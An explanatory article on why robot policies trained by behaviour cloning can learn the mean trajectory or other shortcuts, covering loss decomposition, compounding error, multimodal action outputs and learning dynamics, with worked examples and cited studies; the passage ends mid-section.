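# Why sequence models trained by imitation memorise average behaviour instead of learning the task

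## Imitation learning with sequence models

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task from recordings of a teacher doing it. The teacher may be a person steering a robot arm by remote control, a driver whose car records the steering and pedals, or another program. Training produces a *policy*, a function that maps what the agent observes, and any statement of what it should do, to its next action or actions. The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. For example, it can be hard to write a reward function that produces a grasp a person could easily demonstrate, as Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024).

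A policy can closely match recorded demonstrations without having learned the task. It may output the average of the demonstrations, or repeat a familiar one, even when the scene or the request calls for something else. Such a policy has learned a *shortcut*, a rule that predicts the teacher's actions on the training data but does not depend on what makes those actions right. Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from robot manipulation and driving.

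### The training objective

The dominant way to learn from recordings alone is *behaviour cloning*. It starts from *trajectories*, each the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task, and treats every step as a separate example, with the observation as the question and the teacher's action as the answer. From there it is ordinary supervised learning, much like fitting labels to photographs. Training searches for the policy π that minimises

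L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(oₜ, g), aₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action the teacher took then, g is the *task input* (whatever specifies what the policy should do), and the sum runs over all N recorded steps. The function ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Foster and colleagues begin with the simplest penalty, 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, which suits a game controller with a few buttons. Joint angles vary continuously, so the usual penalty for them is the squared or absolute difference between the predicted and recorded values. A policy that outputs probabilities can instead use log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action.

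This formula has no term for success. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) gives much the same objective, a sum over states from the teacher's trajectories, so the loss evaluates the policy only in situations the teacher encountered. It also weights all steps equally, so closing the gripper, which may decide whether the attempt succeeds, counts no more than a step of moving through empty air.

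### Longer inputs, longer outputs and a task

The simplest policy maps one observation to one action. A *sequence model*, usually a transformer (the architecture behind large language models), can take in and output more than one step at a time. Its input can include a history of past observations and actions, which helps because people do not act on the current view alone. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in simulation in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. In a task where two arms hand over a hammer, a network with a memory of earlier steps succeeded in 71% of attempts and one without in 17%. On their hardest task, however, which ends with hanging a wrench on a small frame, memory raised success from 20% to 67% when the policies worked from camera images but lowered it from 29% to 19% when they received exact object positions.

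A sequence model can predict several future actions at once, called a *chunk*. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) built Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), whose policy predicts in a single pass the joint positions that a human operator would command over the coming time steps. Diffusion and flow matching instead refine random noise into one plausible chunk over several passes. They preserve distinct ways of doing a task, which, as *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) notes, plain regression tends to average away.

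A policy for a single task needs no task input. When the training data mix tasks, the same scene can precede different actions, so the policy needs an input that identifies the task, such as an instruction in words, an image of the desired result or a video of someone doing the task. *Just Ask for Generalization* (Jang, 2021) describes the approach as learning p(y | x, task) for many related tasks, then supplying the wanted task at test time and relying on the network to generalise. One of its examples is Decision Transformer, a sequence model that also takes as input the amount of reward the rest of the attempt should bring. But training does not treat the task input differently from any other input, so where the scene already identifies the task, the network can reach an equally low loss without using the instruction.

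### From driving networks to vision-language-action models

Behaviour cloning goes back to ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's driving network of the late 1980s. Deep networks revived the approach for self-driving cars around 2016, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a similar use of them to fly a quadrotor along forest trails. A policy without a task input can manage while there is one road to follow. At an intersection, the same view can precede a left turn or a right turn, so conditional imitation learning, described in *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016), gives the network an additional input for what the driver intends. One-shot imitation went further by using a complete demonstration as the task input, for example of one way to stack some blocks. The policy then has to reach the same result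 from a different starting layout.

The current form is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, Toyota Research Institute, 2025) describes VLAs as central to building general-purpose robots. These models learn largely by imitation, from collections such as Open X-Embodiment, which pools over a million trajectories from 22 robot types. VLAs in use in 2026 include π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T N1.7, which *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares. The datasets and networks are far larger than ALVINN's, but the objective is still essentially to predict what the demonstrator did.

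### Running the policy

In *closed-loop control*, the agent observes the result of each action before it acts again. *Open-loop replay* repeats a fixed series of recorded actions without using observations, as a simple factory arm does. It works as long as every object is where it was in the recording.

Chunked policies, which execute several predicted steps before predicting again, lie in between. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) let ACT execute 100 steps per prediction, a little over three seconds at the recordings' 30 frames per second. Two VLAs, π0.5 and SmolVLA, executed 50 steps, and Diffusion Policy executed 24. If somebody moves the target during a chunk, the arm continues with the steps already predicted. It is therefore hard to tell from a video of one successful attempt whether a policy responds to the scene, and testing this requires moving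 something and watching how the arm reacts.

Closed-loop control has a difficulty of its own, because each action helps to determine the next observation. A small mistake takes the arm slightly off the teacher's path, into a situation that the demonstrations cover less well, where a further mistake is likelier. This is *compounding error*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem for a policy that picks a wrong action with probability ε per step, averaged over the situations the teacher visits:

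J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over T steps, π* is the teacher's policy, and the cost of each step is at most 1. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps a single error can affect. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of ε then allows an error there with probability Tε, and a policy that never recovers can incur the maximum cost on all T steps.

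The table gives the expected number of lost steps for a policy that errs on one step in a thousand. It covers three cases: each error loses only the step on which it happens, the policy never recovers from its first error, and the loss equals the theorem's upper bound.

| Steps in the task | Errors stay isolated | No recovery | Ceiling, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
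| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling a short task nearly quadruples the loss. At 1,000 steps, about half a minute of control at 30 actions per second, the policy has only a 37% chance of getting through without an error. (The ceiling stops mattering beyond that point, since nobody can lose more steps than there are; Rajaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε.)

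The argument holds even for a policy that has learned exactly the right rule and applies it with a little noise. A failure late in a long attempt is therefore weak evidence that the policy has memorised anything. By contrast, a policy that replays the wrong trajectory can be wrong from the first step.

It is less clear how often the total error grows with the square of T in practice. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger, which runs the learned policy, asks the teacher for the right action in the states it reached, and retrains on all the data collected. When mistakes are easy to recover from, the total error then grows only in proportion to T. But *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* covers block-stacking experiments in which plain cloning did as well as DAgger. Foster and colleagues later proved that cloning with the log loss can achieve growth in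 proportion to T from recordings alone, provided that the teacher is deterministic, the same policy is used at every time step, and the class of policies considered contains the teacher's.

Imitation may work less well for robots because their actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with T, even though the system damps disturbances on its own. In their simulations, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain regression, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the drift further. The exponential growth is also a worst case. When Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walker with continuous actions, its shortfall against the teacher did not grow with the length of the walk.

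### Prediction loss and success

Researchers usually evaluate a supervised model by its loss on held-out data, which here means demonstrations not used in training. A policy's *success rate* when it runs matters more, and held-out loss can be a very poor predictor of it.

Cowling trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations of a low-cost arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket, and compared their held-out error with their results in 930 attempts on the real robot. The policy with the lowest held-out error, a Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. The arm never left its rest position in 96% of those attempts. The demonstrations began with a short idle stretch before the operator moved, and a policy that holds still predicts those frames perfectly. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this fault because the operator eventually moved in all of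 them. After Cowling cut the idle stretch from the training data, success in matched models rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70.

The tests covered one task in one laboratory, under dimmer light than in the recordings, and errors are only roughly comparable between policies because their chunks differ in length. SmolVLA and π0.5 share a chunk length, so their errors are easier to compare. With 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were nearly equal, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Loss on the training demonstrations was even more misleading. Models trained on only 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly but did worst on the robot. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 with 100, even though its loss on the original 12 got worse.

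Other groups find a weaker link between held-out loss and success. Mandlekar and colleagues report that the version of a policy with the lowest held-out loss succeeded 10% to 100% less often than the best version. Across 27 VLA variants in simulation, Huang and colleagues measured a rank correlation of −0.61 between held-out error and success, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. Most of the average error came from long movements through free space, which a robot can perform in many equally good ways. The correlation strengthened to −0.87 when they counted only the brief stretches that decide the outcome, such as the grasp, and aligned predictions with the way the robot executes them. Held-out error is therefore informative about behaviour near the teacher's path.

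### Three rungs of testing

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the test differs from the training data. Suppose the demonstrations show a robot putting a red cup on a plate and, separately, opening a drawer. A *trained instance* repeats one of those demonstrations, with the cup where it stood in the recording. A *new instance* is the same task with the cup somewhere else. A *novel task* requires behaviour that nobody demonstrated, such as putting the cup in the drawer.

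The boundaries are unclear in practice, and authors draw them differently. When Cowling's study used 200 demonstrations, every test position of the ball was within 11 millimetres of a training position. The ball is 29 millimetres across, so those tests barely count as new instances. The TRI LBM Team calls a task "unseen" if it is missing from pretraining, then trains the policy on demonstrations of that task before testing. This is a useful measure of how quickly a policy learns a task from examples, but the task is no longer new when the policy is tested.

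Ordinary held-out demonstrations come from the trained tasks, so they reach the second rung at best. Researchers can record demonstrations of a new task solely for scoring, as Huang and colleagues did for five tasks absent from training. On those tasks, the correlation between raw error and success weakened to −0.36, partly because many policies hardly ever succeeded.

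## The mean trajectory and why the training loss favours it

Suppose one demonstration shows an arm reaching left for an object and another shows it reaching right. A policy trained with squared error will predict a path halfway between them unless it uses something in its input to tell the two apart. If the policy ignores the object, the halfway path minimises the training loss. Predicting this path can remove most of the loss even though the arm never reaches the object.

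### Squared error and the conditional mean

Let φ stand for the *features* the policy uses, meaning whatever in the observation and the task input actually affects its output. Wherever φ is the same, the policy makes the same prediction, p. Take all the training steps that share one value of φ, and let m = E[a | φ] be the average of the teacher's actions in those steps. The expected squared error is

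E[(p − a)² | φ] = (p − m)² + Var(a | φ)

This follows from writing p − a as (p − m) + (m − a), squaring it and averaging over a. The cross term vanishes because the deviations m − a average to zero, which leaves (p − m)² plus the variance of a. The variance does not depend on p, so the best prediction is p = m, the *conditional mean*. With several joints or coordinates, the argument holds for each one separately.

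In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) derived this result for neural networks in general. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, least-squares training yields the conditional average of the targets, and the remaining loss is the targets' average variance around it. Bishop also warned that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. One of his test problems was a robot arm whose hand can reach the same point with different joint angles.

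The result depends on which information the network uses, and it may use much less than the camera recorded. If its output varies only with elapsed time t, its best possible output is E[a | t], the average of the demonstrated actions at each time step. These averages form the *mean trajectory*.

Switching to absolute error does not solve the problem, because the best prediction is then the median. When half the demonstrations go left and half go right by the same distance, every prediction between the two has the same expected error, so the loss does not favour either side. If most demonstrations go left, the median is the leftward action, and a policy that uses only time will reach left wherever the object is.

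### How much of the loss depends on the scene

Let c stand for everything in the scene and the task input that determines what the teacher should do, such as where the object lies or what the instruction asks for. The variance of the actions across the dataset then has three parts:

Var(a) = Var(E[a | t]) + E[Var(E[a | t, c] | t)] + E[Var(a | t, c)]

The first term measures how much the mean trajectory moves during an attempt, which is the part that time explains. The second measures how far the average action for each situation departs from the mean trajectory at the same moment, which is the part that the task explains. The last term is the remainder, which contains the teacher's unsteadiness, differences in pace, and free choices between equally good ways of doing the task.

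Under squared error, each of these terms is also an amount of loss. A constant prediction incurs all of them. The mean trajectory removes the time term, and a policy that also uses c removes the task term. The relative size of the terms therefore shows how much of the loss a policy can remove by taking the scene into account. When an arm travels a long way to destinations that are close together, the time term is by far the largest.

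### An arm that reaches to either side

In a simple example, an arm takes four steps to reach an object slightly to its left or right, with equal numbers of demonstrations for each side. Each action is a target position. The forward targets are 0, 10, 20 and 30 cm for both sides. The sideways targets are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 cm, positive for the right and negative for the left.

| Step | Forward (cm) | Sideways (cm) | Squared error of the mean trajectory (cm²) | Share of that error |
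|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ±0.5 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 10 | ±1 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 20 | ±2 | 4 | 18.8% |
| 4 | 30 | ±4 | 16 | 75.3% |

The best constant prediction is 15 cm forward and 0 cm sideways. Its mean squared error is 130.3 square centimetres, of which 125 come from the forward direction. The mean trajectory goes straight ahead and has an error of 5.3 square centimetres. It removes about 96% of the loss without using any information about the object, but the gripper closes 4 cm to one side of it.

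The 96% figure depends on the units. Developers usually rescale the targets before training, and dividing each axis by its own standard deviation would give forward and sideways movement equal weight. The mean trajectory would then remove only half of the loss. But rescaling an axis affects all its steps equally, so the last column of the table would stay the same. The first step, which commits the arm to a side, would still account for only 1.2% of the remaining error.

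A policy that uses the object's position can bring the error in this example to zero, so the mean trajectory is not the best policy. With enough capacity and training, squared error favours the policy that uses the position. But most of the reduction in error here comes before the network has to use the position, and whether training removes the remaining 4% depends partly on the order in which networks learn rules.

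### Two demonstrations with a banana

*Trajectory Transformer Loss Reweighting* (Yeevani, 2024) describes a real robot arm that failed in this way. The dataset had two demonstrations of the six-jointed arm picking up a plastic banana, once on the left and once on the right. The model was a Perceiver, a variant of the transformer. Yeevani normalised positions with a single mean for each axis, computed over all time steps. The arm started at position zero, so the first targets were close to zero in both demonstrations and contributed almost nothing to the loss. The model learned the average of these targets. When it ran, the arm moved to neither side, and by the second step it was in a position that neither demonstration contained.

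The model nevertheless did well in evaluation. On the robot, even when it chose the wrong side, it carried on as though the banana were there. Yeevani inferred that it looked for the banana only at the first step and then relied on the arm's previous position, or on timing information inside the transformer. He presents this explanation as a theory. The account is one developer's anecdote, without success rates or a controlled comparison.

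The worked example suggests that Yeevani gave the good evaluation results too much weight when he took them as a sign that the model could locate the banana. Suppose a policy receives the time and the arm's current position but no view of the object. At the first step it can only predict the average. From the second step on, the recorded arm position is already to the left or right, so the policy can predict every remaining action perfectly. Its mean squared error on the recordings is 0.06 square centimetres, or 0.05% of the constant prediction's error. Such a policy would therefore score very well in an evaluation that supplies recorded arm positions. When it controls the robot, however, its first action leaves the arm in the middle, and it can no longer use the arm's position to tell which side to move to.

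If the policy had to predict all four steps as one chunk from the starting position, it would not have that clue. Ignoring the object would then produce a loss of the full 5.3 square centimetres, 85 times as much, so training would push the policy much harder to take the object into account.

### Giving the early steps more weight

Yeevani's remedy was to multiply the loss at each step by a weight that shrinks by a constant factor r from one step to the next. Counting the first step as t = 0, the weight in an attempt of T steps is

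wₜ = rᵗ · T(1 − r) / (1 − rᵀ)

The fraction makes the weights average 1 for attempts of any length, so reweighting does not change the overall scale of the loss. Yeevani chose r = 0.375 after a search. At lower values the model never fitted the last steps, and at higher values the reweighting made no difference.

In the worked example, this factor raises the first step's share of the mean trajectory's error from 1.2% to about 12%. The last step's share falls from 75% to 42% but remains the largest, because the squared sideways distance quadruples at every step, which more than offsets a factor of 0.375. Equal shares would require a factor of 0.25.

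With the same factor, the eleventh step of a long recording would carry about one eighteen-thousandth of the weight of the first. At 30 actions per second, the policy would learn almost nothing from actions after the first third of a second, including the grasp. The method also assumes that the decision comes at the beginning, but a robot that picks up a cup and then has to choose between two shelves decides halfway through, when the weights are nearly zero.

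Large robot-learning projects have adopted a related measure, giving each position within an action chunk its own mean and scale, usually to make better use of the chunks. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, expresses each action as a difference from the arm's current position, so the first actions in a chunk are small and the later ones vary more. Scaling each position separately evens out the difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* gives a reason closer to Yeevani's, that the method preserves resolution for the near future, where accurate prediction matters more. *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training VLAs, offers the method as an option.

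If the four-step reach were a single chunk, scaling each step separately would turn the sideways targets into plus or minus 1 at every step. The first step would then account for a quarter of the remaining error. Subtracting each step's mean would also remove the forward movement from the targets, because it is the same in every demonstration. A policy that output zeros would follow the mean trajectory, and the entire loss would depend on finding the right side. In practice the benefit is smaller, because a chunk can start anywhere in an attempt, so the statistics for each step mix early and late moments of the task.

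### When more than one action is right

The banana's position is visible in the image and makes one direction right and the other wrong. A model can also learn an average when the observation doesn't determine which choice to make. Dasari and Gupta (2020), in *Transformers for One-Shot Visual Imitation*, give the example of a robot that lifts a cup by its handle from above. It can rotate the gripper by 90 degrees in either direction. The average of the two is no rotation, so the gripper closes on top of the handle and fails.

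Both policies output a mean, but the variance they average over comes from different terms of the split. In the cup example, it comes from the rest of the split, outside the task term, because two actions are still valid after the policy has used everything relevant about the scene and the request. Averaging the banana demonstrations leaves the task term unexplained, because the model did not use the task information in its input.

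The same recordings can move from one case to the other when the policy's inputs change. In each recording of a widely used simulated kitchen dataset, a person completes four of seven possible chores. Without a task input, several next chores are valid, and the teacher's choice among them counts as free variation. If the policy receives an instruction naming the chore, that variation belongs to the task term, and a policy that still averages over chores is not using the instruction.

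### Outputs that can represent several actions

A distribution with more than one peak is *multimodal*, and each peak is a mode. Bishop avoided averaging valid answers by letting the network output such a distribution. His *mixture density network* predicts the centres, widths and weights of several bell curves, and training maximises the probability that their weighted sum gives to the recorded target. For the cup, one curve can be centred at −90 degrees and the other at +90, so the robot samples one valid angle or the other. Dasari and Gupta used a similar mixture and found that two components worked best in most of their experiments.

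Discretised outputs achieve the same by turning regression into classification. *Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui et al., 2022) starts by grouping all demonstrated actions into k clusters. For each cluster, its transformer (BeT) predicts a probability and a small correction to the cluster's centre. At run time the policy samples a cluster and adds the correction to its centre. Of the corrections, training penalises only the one for the cluster that contains the recorded action, so the loss does not pull them toward an average of distant clusters.

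They tested BeT on deliberately varied demonstrations. In a simulated task, a robot had to push two blocks into two target squares, in either order and either pairing. BeT placed both blocks in 71% of 1,000 attempts. None of the six other methods ever did, partly because they kept switching between plans. In the kitchen, BeT completed at least four chores in 44% of attempts, against 24% for the best alternative, while a plain network trained with squared error completed none. Regression can still work on multimodal data, however. The same plain network reached the goal in 98% of attempts in a driving simulator, although some demonstrations passed a building on the left and others on the right.

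These methods all estimate a distribution over actions given the features the network uses. If those features include only the time, the best estimate for the banana scene is an even chance of left and right. A sampled action then commits the arm to one side, and later steps follow from its position, so the motion looks purposeful even though it reaches the wrong side half the time. Success in this two-sided example would rise from zero to about 50% without the policy having learned anything about the object, and a benchmark that reported only the average success rate could make this look like partial understanding.

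Discretising the output changes the incentive to look. Under log loss, an even guess between two bins has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, whether the bins are 1 cm or 8 cm apart. For a policy that uses only time, the first step of the worked example would therefore account for a quarter of the loss that comes from not knowing the side, provided the bins are narrow enough to separate −0.5 cm from +0.5 cm. If both targets fall into the same BeT cluster, the correction averages them again because it is trained with squared error.

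Diffusion and flow policies also produce averages when the network fails to learn how the output depends on the input. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, trained small networks on y = sin(1/x), which has exactly one correct output for each input but oscillates ever faster near zero. Regression averaged the oscillations away. A flow model gave the same average when its starting noise was fixed at zero, and scattered outputs when the noise was random. The network's limited capacity caused this failure, whereas a shortcut can keep a network from using information that it could have learned to use. A richer output distribution cannot fix either problem, because the network still has not learned the dependence on the input.

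### Does multimodality explain the success of generative policies?

Policies that generate actions by diffusion or flow matching have often outperformed regression, and researchers commonly attributed this to their ability to represent several valid actions. Tests on standard benchmarks since 2025 give little support to that explanation. Pan and colleagues compared flow and regression policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures. Flow was better by more than 5% on only a few tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. On the kitchen task, where BeT's regression baseline had completed no chores, regression did about as well as flow. The older comparison was between a simple network and a transformer, so it could not separate the effect of the output method from that of the architecture.

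The researchers also looked directly for separate modes. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and from a symmetrical starting position the robot can go round either side. Repeated samples from the flow policy all went the same way. The researchers then replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. This should ruin a policy that chooses between distinct modes, but success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on the kitchen task, and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task.

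A third test is less clear-cut. Pan and colleagues collected new demonstrations from a policy that always acts the same way in the same state, which removed any conflict between valid actions. With these demonstrations, flow scored 72% and regression 64%. With the original human demonstrations, they had scored 78% and 58%, so flow's advantage shrank from 20 points to 8. Pan and colleagues emphasise that flow still did better, but it lost more than half its advantage. Variety in the human data may account for some of that loss, although the new demonstrations came from a flow policy and could differ from the originals in other ways too.

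Their own explanation is that flow policies refine an action over several passes, with a training target at every pass and noise added during training. A simpler policy with two passes and no learned distribution matched flow policies on most tasks. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found no significant multimodality in the diffusion policies it trained, which is consistent with the absence of modes.

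*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) estimated the number of distinct modes among action chunks that followed similar observations in the benchmark data. The estimates were between 1.0 and 1.1 for Push-T, LIBERO and Meta-World, three common simulation benchmarks, and at most 1.23 for the kitchen. Regression was competitive on these datasets, as one would expect if there is little variety to average.

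Regression failed completely where several actions really were valid. On four synthetic navigation tasks with 2 to 16 routes, it followed the invalid average and never succeeded. It also scored 0% with a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. Another policy collapsed onto a single grasp during training and still succeeded in 85% of attempts, so a policy could succeed on that task by avoiding the average, without reproducing the teacher's full variety. Variety also didn't guarantee success. On the two navigation tasks with 16 routes, generative policies found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts.

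Sparse data help to explain why trained policies reproduce so few modes. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a dataset seldom contains two different actions for the same observation, and a network can fit each recorded action as if it were the only valid one. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training diffusion policies on a synthetic teacher that chose among four valid actions. With 1,000 training actions, one per observation, the policy reproduced a single mode for each training observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 uncovered hardly any more. With the same number of actions divided among ten observations, 100 for each, it reproduced all four modes evenly. At 100,000 training actions, one per observation was enough, because the policy had begun to generalise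 between nearby observations.

A diffusion policy trained on a small dataset may memorise the action that the teacher happened to take, rather than average the valid actions or represent the choice between them.

Driving without a planned route is a clearer case of real choice. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a basic diffusion policy that could represent both left and right turns but behaved inconsistently in city driving. To fix this, the paper proposes adding an ordinary regression output during training and removing it before the policy drives.

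Most of the evidence against multimodality comes from simulated benchmarks, many of which train one task at a time. Pan and colleagues do not settle how much multimodality appears when a policy learns many tasks together, and Datres and colleagues have not yet measured it in large collections of real robot data.

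## What makes a rule a shortcut, and why it is learned first

The mean trajectory has a low loss but misses the object. Outside robotics, too, it is common for networks to do well on a test without the ability it was meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many such cases as shortcut learning and classifies decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training data. A shortcut also works on new examples from the same source, which is what an ordinary held-out set contains, but it fails when the data change systematically, whereas the *intended solution* keeps working.

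In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these locations, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but performed at chance when the shapes moved. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures marks shape as the right answer. People assume it is, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

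A policy trained by imitation can do well on prediction loss, on the task, or on both. A policy that outputs the mean trajectory does well only on loss. One that recognises a familiar scene and repeats the recorded trajectory does well on both until the scene changes. Both policies have learned shortcuts, because their actions do not depend on what makes the teacher's actions right. However, the mean trajectory fits the definition of a shortcut only if a low loss counts as good performance.

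### Overfitting, underspecification and wrong causes

An *overfitted* network has stored details of individual training examples, so its error is higher on new examples from the same source. The mean trajectory has about the same error on new demonstrations as on the training ones, because it does not depend on the details of any of them. The two problems are sometimes confused because people use "memorise" for both. They are also harder to tell apart when held-out demonstrations nearly duplicate the training ones, because a network that has stored individual trajectories can then have low error on the held-out ones too.

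D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. Incidental choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights, then determine which predictor the developer gets. When they retrained vision, language and medical models and changed only such choices, the copies had similar held-out scores but behaved differently in stress tests. Underspecification is a property of the training procedure, while a shortcut is one rule that the procedure may return, and different seeds can lead to different shortcuts. The mean trajectory is a poor example of underspecification, because a policy that uses the object's position has a clearly lower loss (0 against 5.3 square centimetres in the four-step reach).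 A policy that infers the side from the arm's own position comes much closer to that lower loss, at 0.06.

In other cases the rule with the best held-out score is the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues describe networks that diagnose skin lesions from photographs and rely on the ink that doctors draw around lesions they judge cancerous. The doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a network that ignored the ink would score worse. Retraining with a new seed doesn't help, because every well-trained copy should have the same fault. The usual diagnosis is that the network has the wrong causal model, since it relies on a consequence of the doctor's judgement instead of on the disease. Some imitation shortcuts are of this kind, including the causal confusion of driving policies that treat a sign of braking as a reason to brake. But a shortcut can also rely on a real cause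 and leave out another. The mean trajectory depends on how far the arm has moved, which does help determine the teacher's next action, but it leaves out the object.

### A rule that is right wherever the policy is used

Suppose a fixture on a production line holds every part in exactly the same place. A policy that replays the average recording will be right every time for as long as the fixture stays. It would fail if someone moved the part, but the plant's owner never intended the arm to follow a moving part. Replay is therefore an intended solution if the job is limited to this line, and it costs less and is easier to check than a policy that uses a camera. The same policy is a shortcut if the developer claims that the arm can pick up parts in general.

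Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on its training data and the situations in which people want it to work. Developers should state those situations before they test. Otherwise they can excuse any failure as out of scope, and a critic can make any policy fail by changing the scene enough.

A harder case is a regularity that people maintain. Suppose warehouse staff pack fragile goods in red boxes, and the policy learns to handle red boxes gently. A human worker would use the colour too. Relying on it is reasonable if the company requires the colour code, but risky if staff just happened to pack that way during the week of recording. The recordings would look the same in both cases, so the developer needs information from outside the data to decide whether the policy should rely on colour.

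### Five premises

The argument that training tends to produce a shortcut has five premises:

1. The shortcut predicts the teacher's actions on the training data.
2. It removes most of the loss.
3. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, finds strong and simple regularities before weak and complex ones.
4. The remaining error gives only a weak signal for learning the task.
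5. Held-out demonstrations contain the same cue, so they raise no alarm.

The four-step reach shows how a rule can predict well and remove most of the loss without using the object. Held-out data can fail to expose such a rule. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals, but more scans from the original hospitals would not have revealed the fault. A robotics group that records all its demonstrations at one bench and holds out every tenth one takes the same risk.

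The claims about gradient descent and the remaining error are more open to dispute.

### Strong regularities first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the course of training exactly for a simplified network that has hidden layers but no nonlinear units. They split the correlation between inputs and desired outputs into independent *modes*, each of which pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output. The strength of a mode, s, measures how strongly the two patterns vary together. Let u be the strength that the network has learned so far. With squared error, it follows

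τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow while u is small, speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s. Starting from a small value u₀, the time needed to reach u is

t = (τ / 2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

Apart from the logarithm, learning time is proportional to 1/s, so a mode with half the strength takes about twice as long.

Subtracting the average position from the targets leaves two modes in the four-step reach. One links elapsed time to forward movement, and its strength is the standard deviation of the forward targets, √125 or about 11.2. The other links the object's side, combined with the time, to sideways movement, and its strength is √5.3 or about 2.3. The 1/s rule therefore predicts that the network takes nearly five times as long to learn the side as to learn the forward movement. The table gives the times from the full formula,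 in units of τ, when both modes start at 0.001.

| | Forward movement | Side of the object | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 11.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Time until half learned | 0.42 | 1.68 | 4.0 |
| Time until 99% learned | 0.62 | 2.68 | 4.3 |

The logarithm shortens the delay a little. When the network has learned 99% of the forward movement, it has learned less than 1% of the dependence on the side. By then the loss has fallen by about 96% and its curve is almost flat, so a developer could easily conclude that training has finished.

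But the delay, like the 96% figure, depends on the units. With the usual rescaling, both modes have a strength of 1 and the network learns them together, so the fivefold delay overstates the problem in this example. Rescaling an axis does not help when the task requires a small correction to a large movement along the same axis, as when one object is 2 cm farther away than another.

The model also leaves out much of what a real policy does. Saxe and colleagues assume squared error, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and small initial weights arranged so that the modes do not interfere with one another. Their solutions roughly matched a nonlinear network trained on 32 artificial patterns, but they warn that the match probably depends on the problem. For a robot, the largest omission is vision. The calculation gives the network the object's side as an input, as accessible as the time, whereas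 a policy with a camera has to find the object in the image. Having to find it could lengthen the delay for a network trained from scratch, but a pretrained vision model may already represent the object's position, which would shorten the delay.

In this model, a network with enough hidden units eventually learns every mode, so the shortcut need not be permanent. A network with too few learns only the strongest modes. If it had a single hidden unit, it would learn the forward movement and never the side.

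### Simple cues and complex ones

The linear model cannot represent two cues that carry the same information, because its inputs are uncorrelated. Demonstrations often contain such cues. For example, from the second step of the reach, the arm's position and the object's position both show which way to go.

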